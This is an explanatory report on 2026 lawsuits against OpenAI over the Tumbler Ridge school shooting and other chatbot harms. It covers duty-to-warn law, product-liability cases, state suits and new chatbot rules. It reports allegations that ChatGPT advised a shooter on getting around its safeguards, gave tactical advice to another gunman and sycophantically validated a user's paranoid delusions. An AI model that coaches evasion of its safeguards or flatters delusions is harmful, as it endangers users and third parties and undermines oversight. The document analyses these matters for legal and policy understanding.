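In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. The account was flagged for "gun violence activity and planning", according to one lawsuit described in Bond's (2026) NPR report, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. The company considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), decided that the conversations didn't meet its threshold for doing so, and banned the account. Van Rootselaar then opened a second account, which OpenAI says it found only after the attack.

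On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five children and an education assistant at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School before killing herself. About 25 other people were injured.

OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. The Wall Street Journal revealed the ban later that month, and OpenAI confirmed it. The plaintiffs allege that employees leaked the story because they "could no longer stomach the company's silence", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Sam Altman told the town in a letter dated 23 April that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

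Altman apologised for a decision, but did not say that it broke OpenAI's rules or any law. By then the company faced one lawsuit, filed in British Columbia on 9 March by the parents of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom the shooter critically wounded. They alleged that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" of a planned mass attack, according to The Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). On 29 April Gebala's lawyers and the families of the six people killed at the school filed seven suits in federal court in San Francisco. People who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed another 30 on 2 September. The government of British Columbia sued in October.

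### Who decided not to call the police

The two sides agree on some of the facts but disagree about what OpenAI's investigators recommended, who made the decision and how ChatGPT behaved.

| Issue | OpenAI's account | The plaintiffs' allegation |
|---|---|---|
| The conversations flagged in June 2025 | They broke its usage policy but did not meet the threshold for a referral | Investigators saw "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP |
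| The decision | Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs, was not involved, and public relations played no part | Lehane or someone under him overruled the investigators, and Altman approved |
| The second account | OpenAI did not know about it until after the attack | The ban was easy to evade, and OpenAI's own help page explained how to register again |
| ChatGPT's replies | It refused more than 1,800 prompts and recommended professional help more than 500 times | It deepened the shooter's fixation on violence |

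The allegation about Lehane first appeared in the September suits. The lawyers made it "on information and belief", meaning the plaintiffs believe it but don't know it directly, and did not name Lehane as a defendant. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had taken part in the original decision. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department report to him.

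That denial doesn't rule out disagreement among the staff. Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* reports that some members of the safety team had urged the company to alert the authorities. So there is better evidence that employees disagreed than that a political adviser overruled them. The plaintiffs could also win without proving that the adviser did so, because OpenAI could have been careless in setting the threshold even if the right people applied it in good faith. Proof of an override for publicity reasons would mainly make OpenAI look worse, and could support a larger award.

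### Knowing about a danger

The failure-to-act frame, which blames a company for ignoring a danger it knew about, appeals even to people who see ChatGPT as a neutral tool. If a hotel cleaner finds a written plan for an attack in a guest's room, most people would expect the hotel to call the police, even though it had no part in making the plan. Similarly, a jury could blame OpenAI for not alerting police in June 2025 without deciding whether ChatGPT had made Van Rootselaar more violent.

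The plaintiffs must still prove causation, but a different kind of causation: that a call to the police would probably have prevented the attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the police had an 80% chance of following up the tip, then an 80% chance of finding grounds to intervene, and then a 70% chance of choosing a measure that still worked eight months later. Each step is likely, but the chance of all three is only about 45% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7), which falls short of "more likely than not". What the local police already knew about her could raise or lower that figure considerably.

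The Gebala suit also alleges that ChatGPT pushed the shooter "toward the attack" and accuses OpenAI of aiding and abetting a mass shooting. In September, Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on getting around its safeguards. If the conversations confirm this, OpenAI's role went beyond failing to alert police.

OpenAI first tried to move the dispute to Canada, with its lawyers arguing that any case belonged in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). Eby blamed the September suits on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation, which he called "inexcusable and disgraceful" (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*).

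On 7 December OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that it had no legal duty to alert the police. OpenAI also says that Van Rootselaar disliked ChatGPT's updates in autumn 2025 and wrote that she would use another AI model, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. The counts of refusals and recommendations come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which summarises the motion based on a TechCrunch report.

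The drop in use helps OpenAI dispute that ChatGPT drove her to the attack, since she may have been talking mostly to something else by then. It doesn't affect what the company should have done in June. On that question, the 1,800 refusals could even hurt OpenAI, because they suggest that the model often declined to help but also that the company's software kept detecting requests it should not fulfil. How much they hurt depends on how many came from the first account, which staff had reviewed, rather than the second, which OpenAI says it didn't know about.

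On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal the conversations quoted in the suits, allowing only narrow redactions for weapons guidance and the names of third parties. The defendants had cited the continuing police investigation as a reason for sealing them, but the RCMP had not asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. The two sides were still arguing over the complete logs.

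### The comparison with therapists

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and released him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who finds, or should have found, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. This duty is an exception to the general rule that people are not liable for crimes committed by others, and it rests on the "special relationship" between therapist and patient.

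The Gebala suit argues that ChatGPT falls within that exception because OpenAI created a special relationship by "engaging in the unlicensed practice of therapy". It cites Altman's July 2025 statement that young people use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach". OpenAI replies that it doesn't have the duty of a psychotherapist whose patient makes "a serious threat against a readily identifiable person".

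OpenAI's wording contains two objections, that it is not a therapist and that the duty depends on an identifiable victim. California precedent supports the second. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court rejected a claim against a county that had released a boy who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood. He killed one within a day of his release. A threat against a particular school would be narrower than that, so the strength of the objection depends largely on how specific Van Rootselaar had been by June 2025.

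A company that scans conversations also differs from a therapist in practical ways. A therapist has met the patient and can ask what a remark meant. OpenAI's reviewers read text from strangers, some of whom are writing fiction, and the reviewers may not know a user's real name or location. But the company can have a far fuller record than a therapist's notes, and it can check whether the user has a second account. It also writes its own standard for reporting, while licensing boards and courts hold therapists to a professional standard.

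A therapist can also keep seeing a dangerous patient. OpenAI's ban was meant to stop misuse, but it left the company unable to monitor someone it had just judged worrying, at least through that account. Banning someone without referring them to police may therefore be the worst combination, because the person remains as dangerous as before and fewer people are paying attention.

If courts do extend the duty, they will have to decide whether it applies only when a company actually knows of a threat or also when it should have known. The first standard would give companies a reason not to look for threats, while the second would push every company to read more of its users' conversations.

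### Florida State University

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. According to chat logs that Mother Jones obtained, ChatGPT gave the accused man tactical advice just before the shooting. OpenAI says that shortly afterwards it identified an account linked to him and "proactively" gave information to the police.

The legal cases over the two shootings have nearly opposite strengths. In Florida, plaintiffs can point to a specific exchange close to the attack to argue that the product helped. But OpenAI says nobody at the company knew about the man beforehand, which would weaken a claim that it failed to act. In Tumbler Ridge, the company had reviewed and banned the shooter's account, but months before the attack.

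Florida's attorney general is pursuing OpenAI through a criminal investigation and a civil suit. Bond described the investigation, which concerns the university shooting, as still under way in September 2026. The suit, filed in June against OpenAI and Altman, is the first by any state against the company. It accuses them of marketing ChatGPT as safe, including for children, and of failing to warn users that it could be dangerous. This is mainly a deception claim, which the state can pursue without proving that ChatGPT caused the shooting. A criminal case would be much harder because prosecutors would generally have to prove a guilty state of mind beyond reasonable doubt. OpenAI denies wrongdoing.

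The Gebala suit, one of those brought by the Canadian families, cites the Florida shooting, a bombing in Las Vegas and a school stabbing in Finland to argue that by June 2025 OpenAI knew people used ChatGPT to prepare for violence. These incidents make it harder to call such use unforeseeable, but they don't show that OpenAI should have recognised this particular user as one of the few who would act.

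### New thresholds and a Canadian bill

In August 2025, two months after the ban, OpenAI had said publicly that people review threats of serious harm to others and may refer extreme cases to the police, according to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. The company set out a revised policy on 28 April 2026, the day before the families sued in San Francisco. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that the company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The criteria can now cover a user who never states the target, means and timing of an attack. Software flags the conversations, trained staff read them in context, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

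The flexibility addresses one likely reason for missing someone like Van Rootselaar. But the word "imminent" remains, and her attack came eight months after the ban. OpenAI did not say in the post whether her account would now meet the threshold.

On 30 October OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, or about two a day. It gave no figure for earlier periods, so outsiders cannot tell how much its practice changed after Tumbler Ridge. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company also did not say which countries the referrals went to or how many led to arrests. OpenAI promised to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027, reduce the detail ChatGPT gives about past mass attacks, tighten limits on weapons information for teenagers, and add the ability to end a chat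 with someone who keeps fixating on hurting another person.

All of this is voluntary. The Gebala suit seeks a court order requiring OpenAI to keep out users it has banned for violent misuse and to alert the police to anyone its systems identify as a "real-world risk of violence". Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, also wants a legal duty to report. He told NPR that only people who profit from the technology examine the companies' safety systems.

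Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June. It would give chatbot companies a duty to act "responsibly" and require them to have crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). A crisis protocol could mean anything from displaying a helpline number to calling the police. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the law was urgently needed but fell short of what the province wanted. *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (Ridder, 2026) reports that Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in the province, wanted the bill to do more about sycophancy.

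After reports that ChatGPT had coached the shooter, Prime Minister Mark Carney promised on 29 September that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn. The Canadian Press could not determine whether he meant the existing bill or something new.

### Privacy, false alarms and police visits

A referral to police can work largely as supporters hope. In 2026 a former Goldman Sachs analyst in Florida typed specific threats into ChatGPT to kill his ex-girlfriend. OpenAI's software flagged the threats, staff reviewed them, and the company reported them to the FBI, which informed the local sheriff. According to the Chinese business site Huxiu, detectives matched the logs with texts he had sent her. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, with a ban on contacting her or owning guns. The case resembled *Tarasoff* in having a named target and a clear threat, which makes it the easiest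 kind to judge.

In another, more troubling arrest, a Brazilian farmer spent 54 days in custody after OpenAI passed on conversations in which he allegedly discussed killing his son and attacking police officers. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, nobody reading the file could tell whether the chatbot had encouraged him or whether he was making up a story with it.

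Mistakes are hard to avoid because so few users are planning an attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 out of 100 million users are. Software flags 90 of them, but it also flags one in every 10,000 other users, or about 10,000 people. Human reviewers refer 80 of the 90 to the police and dismiss 99% of the false alarms. The police would receive about 180 names, of which about 100 would be wrong, and 20 real attackers would be missed. A company can't report everyone its software flags, because nearly all of the 10,000 or so names would be wrong. OpenAI has not published what share of its referrals are mistaken.

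Other companies make referrals too. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026), the consultant Brinsa describes two that Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, made within six weeks. Brinsa found no published threshold for either. In one, a user had allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive. A little-known local site, The San Francisco Focal, reports that Anthropic gave police the details of users who made threats in Claude conversations even when its own security staff doubted the threats. If so, Anthropic may have a lower threshold for reporting threats against its own employees, which is understandable but leaves users unsure what will be reported.

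Users who expect a company to report them may stop confiding in the chatbot, or move to one that doesn't scan conversations. A dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* similarly argued that patients would avoid treatment and that violence would increase. The economist Griffin Edwards provided some evidence for this view in 2014, when he estimated that mandatory state duty-to-warn laws had raised homicides by about 5%. But that result may not apply to chatbots, because a patient who avoids therapy loses professional treatment, whereas it is unclear what a violent person loses by avoiding ChatGPT.

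A police visit can also endanger someone in distress. About a fifth of the people American police have shot dead since 2015 had shown signs of mental illness, according to the Washington Post's database. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, "to respect people's privacy", according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*. That policy is sensible for most users, but some are a danger to others as well as to themselves. Mother Jones describes Van Rootselaar as suicidal, and a reviewer who sees mainly despair in such a person's messages may send a helpline number when other people are also in danger.

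## Chatbots as defective products in court, 2026

The Tumbler Ridge families blame OpenAI for failing to act on one user whom its staff had reviewed. Most other plaintiffs claim more broadly that OpenAI built ChatGPT in a way that endangered people its staff had never heard of. Their lawyers borrowed this approach from lawsuits against social media companies. Those companies could rely on Section 230 and the First Amendment, but both defences work best against complaints about words and pictures. A plaintiff who complains about a feature the company built, such as a notification or a reward for frequent use, has a better chance of reaching a jury.

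### From a speed filter to a jury verdict

In 2017 three young men died in Wisconsin after their car reached 123 mph and hit a tree. Shortly before the crash, one of them opened a Snapchat filter that showed his speed. The parents of two of the men sued Snap, the app's maker. They alleged that many users believed Snapchat would reward them for recording a speed above 100 mph, and that Snap knew this and did too little about it.

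A trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230, but a federal appeals court revived it in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Section 230 bars claims that treat a company as the publisher of someone else's information. The court reasoned that the parents were treating Snap as a manufacturer, and that Snap could have made the filter safer without policing anybody's messages. Snap had also created the filter and the reward system. The court did not consider whether the filter had caused the crash. Snap removed the filter a few weeks after the ruling.

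Lawyers for young people then applied this reasoning to whole platforms. Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees hundreds of coordinated social media cases in Los Angeles, dismissed the plaintiffs' product liability claims in October 2023. She let their negligence claims proceed, along with a claim that Meta had fraudulently concealed risks, according to a later ruling in the same cases, *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024). The plaintiffs still described the platforms as badly designed, but they now had to prove that the companies had been careless.

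As the first trial approached, Kuhl ruled that experts could testify about the platforms' design, but that a company could not be liable for allowing particular content to appear, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm* reports that she admitted 10 of the 11 proposed experts and barred them from discussing the companies' intent. That November she rejected the Section 230 defence again and sent three cases to trial, according to Atkins's *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (2025).

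The plaintiff in the first of them was a 20-year-old Californian known in court as K.G.M. She said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and that features such as autoplay, notifications and endless feeds had kept her on the apps and damaged her mental health. Snap and TikTok settled before the trial. Meta blamed her turbulent home life, and YouTube argued that it was not a social media site.

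On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. It awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta, and $3 million in punitive damages. In total, Meta owed $4.2 million and YouTube $1.8 million. Under California's substantial-factor test, the apps did not have to be the main cause of her problems, so she could win on what was essentially an amplifier account despite Meta's evidence about her family.

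Both companies said they would appeal. They have a serious objection to how Kuhl separated design from content, because an endless feed would not hook anyone if the posts were dull. If the harm depends on what people see, an appeals court could decide that the plaintiffs were suing over posts and videos rather than the design.

### Meta's settlement with the states

Meta faced a much larger claim that summer from most states, which had sued it, alleging that it designed Facebook and Instagram to keep young users hooked and misled the public about the risks, according to Reuters' *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026). Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial* reports that a federal judge mostly refused both sides' requests to decide the case without a trial. The trial opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026, with California, Colorado, Kentucky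 and New Jersey going first, and Meta settled eight days later.

JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) puts the main agreement, with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, at up to $17.1 billion. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that Meta guaranteed $12 billion of the $17.1 billion, and that the other $5 billion or so depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar restrictions and payments.

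The changes that Meta agreed to make for users under 18 appear in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026):

- a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift
- a default block on access between midnight and 6am, again unless a parent lifts it
- no notifications overnight or during school hours by default
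- no visible counts of likes, and no filters that imitate cosmetic procedures
- the option of a feed that an algorithm has not personalised

Meta must also estimate users' ages, accept an independent auditor and stop making deceptive statements about its safety features. If its rivals accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night block runs from 10pm to 7am.

Few of these changes affect what anyone may post, so they follow the logic of *Lemmon*. They also go well beyond what a jury could have given K.G.M., because it could award money but not order Meta to change Instagram. Meta expects most of the terms to last ten years. They take effect only if the court approves them, and Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

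Critics told Bansal and Hendrix that the terms were weaker than they looked. Jennifer King, a Stanford researcher, pointed out that infinite scroll remains. The auditor can report problems to a committee of attorneys general, and Meta must then draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness, but it does not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, expected that the states would have to keep the audit reports confidential, which would leave parents unable to judge the results. Individuals and school districts can still sue.

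King also thought the settlement put AI developers on notice that they would not get the years of delay that social media companies had. But because a chatbot composes its own replies, its maker has a weaker Section 230 defence than Meta, though perhaps a stronger free-speech one. OpenAI has already raised a First Amendment defence in a widow's lawsuit over the Florida State University shooting, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

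Sycophancy raises the same difficulty as the human mannerisms of Character.AI's Characters, because making ChatGPT less sycophantic would change what it writes. The families' best response is that sycophancy expresses no particular message. A chatbot trained to agree will agree with two users who hold opposite opinions, so a rule against flattery does not suppress any idea.

### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

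California lets one judge manage similar lawsuits from several counties together, while each plaintiff keeps a separate claim. In the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy approved this arrangement for twelve cases against OpenAI. The cases are now called the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, or JCCP 5431.

The original request covered eight cases. Five concern the deaths of Adam Raine (16), Amaurie Lacey (17), Zane Shamblin (23), Joshua Enneking (26) and Joseph Ceccanti (48), according to the plaintiffs' motion quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Allan Brooks, Hannah Madden and Jacob Irwin brought the other three on their own behalf. The four cases that joined later include one over the killing of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman.

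OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and First County Bank, which represents Adams's estate, opposed it. Coordination saves everyone money and reduces the risk of contradictory rulings, but it delays whoever is furthest ahead, and the Raines had sued first. Murphy paused all twelve cases until a permanent judge took over, which made OpenAI's request for a pause unnecessary.

According to the plaintiffs' motion, all eight original cases accuse OpenAI of releasing an unreasonably dangerous product without enough testing, safeguards or warnings. The motion lists the same five features that the Raines blame, including memory and sycophancy. Four of the cases also claim negligence per se, under which breaking a safety law counts as carelessness in itself. The motion cites California's laws on assisting suicide and involuntary manslaughter.

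A later complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), makes what have become the usual claims. It pleads design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence, and a violation of California's Unfair Competition Law. Because the user, Alice Carrier, died, it also includes a wrongful death claim for her relative's loss and a survival claim, which continues the case she could have brought.

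By December the group had grown to 33 cases, which Judge Ethan Schulman now manages, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest cases is about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death when discussing Stoic philosophy with him and did not end the conversations when he began expressing suicidal thoughts in late March.

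The date makes this case important. OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, so the conversations presumably involved a newer model. They also took place after most of the safety changes that followed the Raine lawsuit. OpenAI can't answer the Habib family by saying it has since replaced the model involved.

By early December, the court had apparently not ruled on the merits of the coordinated cases and had announced no trial date, so nobody yet knows how a California court will treat the central claims.

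### A delusion pleaded as a defect

Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut, in August 2025. Two lawsuits followed that December. First County Bank sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in state court on behalf of Adams's estate. Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court about three weeks later.

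Both complaints describe a man who was already struggling when ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Lyons's complaint mentions his divorce and struggles with alcohol, and says he was "more than ready to believe" the world that ChatGPT created for him. The bank alleges that the chatbot "eagerly accepted every seed of Stein-Erik's delusional thinking". When he said his mother and a friend had tried to poison him, ChatGPT allegedly treated this as part of a coordinated assassination attempt, Courthouse News reported.

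The lawyers turn this amplification into a product claim. They argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to validate its users, and should have expected that some of those users would be paranoid. The validation made one such man's delusions more dangerous, they say, so the design was unsafe. The bank accuses OpenAI of distributing "a defective product that validated a user's paranoid delusions" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Lyons also alleges that neither death would have occurred without the man's "relationship" with ChatGPT.

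On this account, Soelberg's earlier illness is part of the reason the design was dangerous, and OpenAI can't defeat the claim just by proving he was ill. But it can still argue that he would have become violent anyway. The bank's complaint relies on conversations he posted on social media, which may not be typical of the hundreds of hours he spent with the chatbot.

On 13 April 2026 Chief Judge Richard Seeborg ruled on OpenAI's request to dismiss or pause the federal case. OpenAI had argued that the state case was so similar that the federal one should not go ahead. It relied on the *Colorado River* doctrine, named after a 1976 Supreme Court decision, which lets a federal court stand aside for a parallel state case. The doctrine applies only in "exceptional" circumstances (Daily Journal, 2026).

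Seeborg refused because he found "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal one. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he reasoned that ChatGPT might have caused Adams's death by encouraging delusions without causing her son's suicide, or the reverse. The duty to warn could differ too, since OpenAI may have known more about the danger to users than to people around them.

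The five-page order decided only that the federal case could continue alongside the state one. Seeborg did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product, whether its design was defective or whether it contributed to either death. Lyons's law firm, Hagens Berman, lists the order on its website as "Motion to Dismiss Denied". That is accurate but could easily mislead, because judges who deny such motions have usually found that the complaint states a valid legal claim, and Seeborg had not yet considered whether this one did.

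### Product or service

OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). That label could help the company because strict liability applies only to products, and California's version is unusually favourable to plaintiffs. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the state's Supreme Court held that once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused an injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. If ChatGPT is a service, the families lose that advantage and have to prove negligence.

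The company can argue that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product because people log on to it like any other online service, it answers each of them differently, and they receive no physical object. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* acknowledges that courts have typically treated software as a service. In 2023, a California judge dismissed a design claim against Meta because Facebook was "more akin to a service than a product".

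The families can reply that courts created strict liability for companies that sell a standardised item to a mass market, control its design and can spread the cost of injuries across their customers. OpenAI does all of this, since hundreds of millions of people use the same few models. The families can also cite two rulings. In 2023, a federal judge examined social media features one at a time instead of classifying each platform as a whole. The *Garcia* ruling treated Character.AI as a product where the claims concerned its design.

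Judging each feature separately seems more sensible. ChatGPT's memory works much the same way for every user, like a machine part, while an answer to one person's question looks more like advice. But the families could win even if ChatGPT counts as a service, since K.G.M. won after Kuhl had dismissed the product claims.

### What a safer chatbot would be

Plaintiffs can strengthen a design claim by pointing to a safer version the company could have built. The defence can argue that language models have no faulty part to replace. A carmaker can move a steering column, but on this view nobody can find the line of code that led a chatbot to validate a delusion. National Law Review quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in 2025 that when a generative system summarises a document, "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level," why it chooses certain words.

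This argument is weaker than it sounds, because engineers can make a kind of sentence less common without being able to explain any particular example. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's tone within days in April 2025, and GPT-5.4 produced far less delusional content than GPT-4o in the *DelusionEval* tests. Some safeguards, such as the automatic stop that the Raines say OpenAI should have built, don't require a better model.

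OpenAI's better argument is that a model from 2026 doesn't prove anyone could have built it in 2024, and that a stricter chatbot might turn away distressed people whom a warmer one would have helped. Some users do credit GPT-4o with keeping them alive. Under *Barker*, jurors would weigh the loss of such help against the danger, and neither side has good figures for that loss.

A court would also have to describe the safer design clearly enough to enforce it. In a case about a stalker's alleged delusions, the plaintiff wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop providing therapy through ChatGPT, stop generating psychological analyses of identifiable people and add safeguards against reinforcing delusional beliefs, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. It is fairly easy to check whether a chatbot writes a psychological profile of a named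 person. But every model sometimes reinforces a false belief, so an order about delusions, unlike Meta's two-hour limit, would need an agreed test and an acceptable rate of failure.

### Suicide and the chain of causation

Even if a design was defective and contributed to a death, OpenAI can argue that the person's own decision broke the causal link between the two. People who die by suicide usually have several sources of distress, and the great majority of those who discuss suicide with a chatbot do not die. If a callous or flattering reply were enough for liability, the company could be held responsible for harm to a very large number of troubled users. California's old rule in *Tate v. Canonica*, which often protects merely negligent defendants, supports this position.

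The families can rely on a general principle that a later act does not excuse a defendant whose conduct was careless because it risked that act. A landlord who leaves the lock on a building's front door broken can't escape responsibility by blaming the burglar, since the lock is there to keep burglars out. OpenAI trains and tests its models to respond safely to suicidal users because it expects some of them to be in danger. When that training fails and a user dies by suicide, the death is the harm the training was meant to prevent.

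OpenAI can use a long psychiatric history to argue that a person would have died anyway, but the same history makes it harder to call the death a free choice, particularly if the person had lost touch with reality. Soelberg's estate may therefore find it easier to rebut the free-choice argument than the family of a user who thought clearly and planned for months. The verdict for K.G.M. offers little guidance here because she survived and sued over harm to her mental health, an injury that did not depend on any later decision of hers.

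### The eight state lawsuits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. All eight had joined the settlement with Meta seven weeks earlier. They share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the complaints. Florida had sued in June, so judges in nine states may now consider much the same claims.

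The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, especially parents, that its products were safe when they were harmful. They say the company kept up a façade of safety through its non-profit status, which it has largely abandoned, and a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, which it did not fulfil. They also cite the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. They point to whistleblowers and easily bypassed guardrails as evidence that OpenAI knew its products were unsafe.

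The complaints mention violence, suicide and delusions, but also bad tax advice, the collection of children's data and AI agents that act against their users' wishes. A product liability suit could hardly combine such different harms, because each plaintiff would need to prove a separate injury. In a deception suit, they can all serve as evidence against the same claim, that ChatGPT was safe and reliable.

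Framing the harm as deception requires less proof about any particular death than framing it as a product defect. A bereaved family has to show that a defect contributed to the death, whatever else was going wrong in the person's life. A state generally has to show that a company made a claim likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them. If ChatGPT encouraged a teenager to consider suicide, the transcript contradicts a promise of safety even if the teenager was already suicidal or is still alive. State laws vary, and some also require proof of intent.

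On 24 March 2026, a day before the K.G.M. verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer-protection law, partly by misleading people about safety, and imposed $375 million in penalties. The law allows up to $5,000 per violation, so the total implies at least 75,000 violations. The state did not have to prove an injury for each one, whereas K.G.M. had to prove an injury to win $6 million.

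OpenAI can argue that words such as "safe" and "trustworthy" are too vague to be false, and courts allow companies some boasting. It can also argue that a broken pledge is a lie only if the company never meant to keep it. And it can point to its own warnings, including its admission in August 2025 that safeguards may weaken in long conversations. When a group of states subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026, the company told reporters that it took the states' concerns "seriously" and already had measures in place to protect customers, according to Fortune (2026). An age rating will be harder to defend because it tells parents something specific.

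The deception claim carries a lighter burden of proof, but a company can fix a deception by changing what it says. A state that wins only on this claim might get a more candid warning without any change to the chatbot. The October complaints go somewhat further by accusing OpenAI of using sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to manipulate users, which could support demands for a different design. A state also has to address causation if it wants compensation as well as penalties. State AG Report lists damages and restitution among the remedies Florida is seeking, and to recover damages for a particular injury, the state would normally have to prove that OpenAI's conduct caused it.

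## What lawmakers and regulators wrote into rules, 2025 to 2026

Plaintiffs are asking courts to apply existing laws to past conversations. Legislators can write new laws without first establishing what caused a particular death, but most of their rules fit one account of the cause better than others. Requiring chatbots to refer users to a crisis line makes sense if they are acceptable products that people in danger sometimes use. If no safeguard would make companion chatbots suitable for minors, there is a case for keeping minors away from them. A liability law leaves a court to decide whether a particular chatbot was badly made.

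In early December 2026 the main rules and bills stood as follows.

| Rule | Applies to | Main duty | Enforcement and penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York companion law (2025) | AI companions, users of all ages | Say that the chatbot is not human; refer suicidal users to crisis services | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day | In force since November 2025 |
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots, with extra duties for known minors | Crisis protocol, disclosure, break reminders for minors | Injured people can sue for their losses or $1,000 a violation, whichever is greater | In force since January 2026 |
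| California SB 1119, "Adam's Law" | Companion chatbots that children can use | Risk assessments, time limits, crisis response, limits on flattery and romance | Public prosecutors, up to $15,000 per child; harmed children can sue | Signed 10 September 2026; most duties start 1 July 2027 |
| New York S 9051 | Companion chatbots talking to under-18s | No "unsafe" features; age checks | Attorney general; up to $25,000 a violation | Signed 28 October 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
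| GUARD Act (US bill) | AI companions for minors; disclosure for all users | Verify ages and exclude minors | State attorneys general; criminal fines | Passed by a Senate committee in April 2026; not law |
| AI LEAD Act (US bill) | Harm from AI systems | Reasonably safe design and adequate warnings | Federal and state attorneys general and injured people can sue | Introduced September 2025; not law |
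| EU Product Liability Directive | Death, injury and some other losses from defective products | Compensate victims, even without carelessness | Injured people sue in national courts | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

### Disclosure and crisis referral

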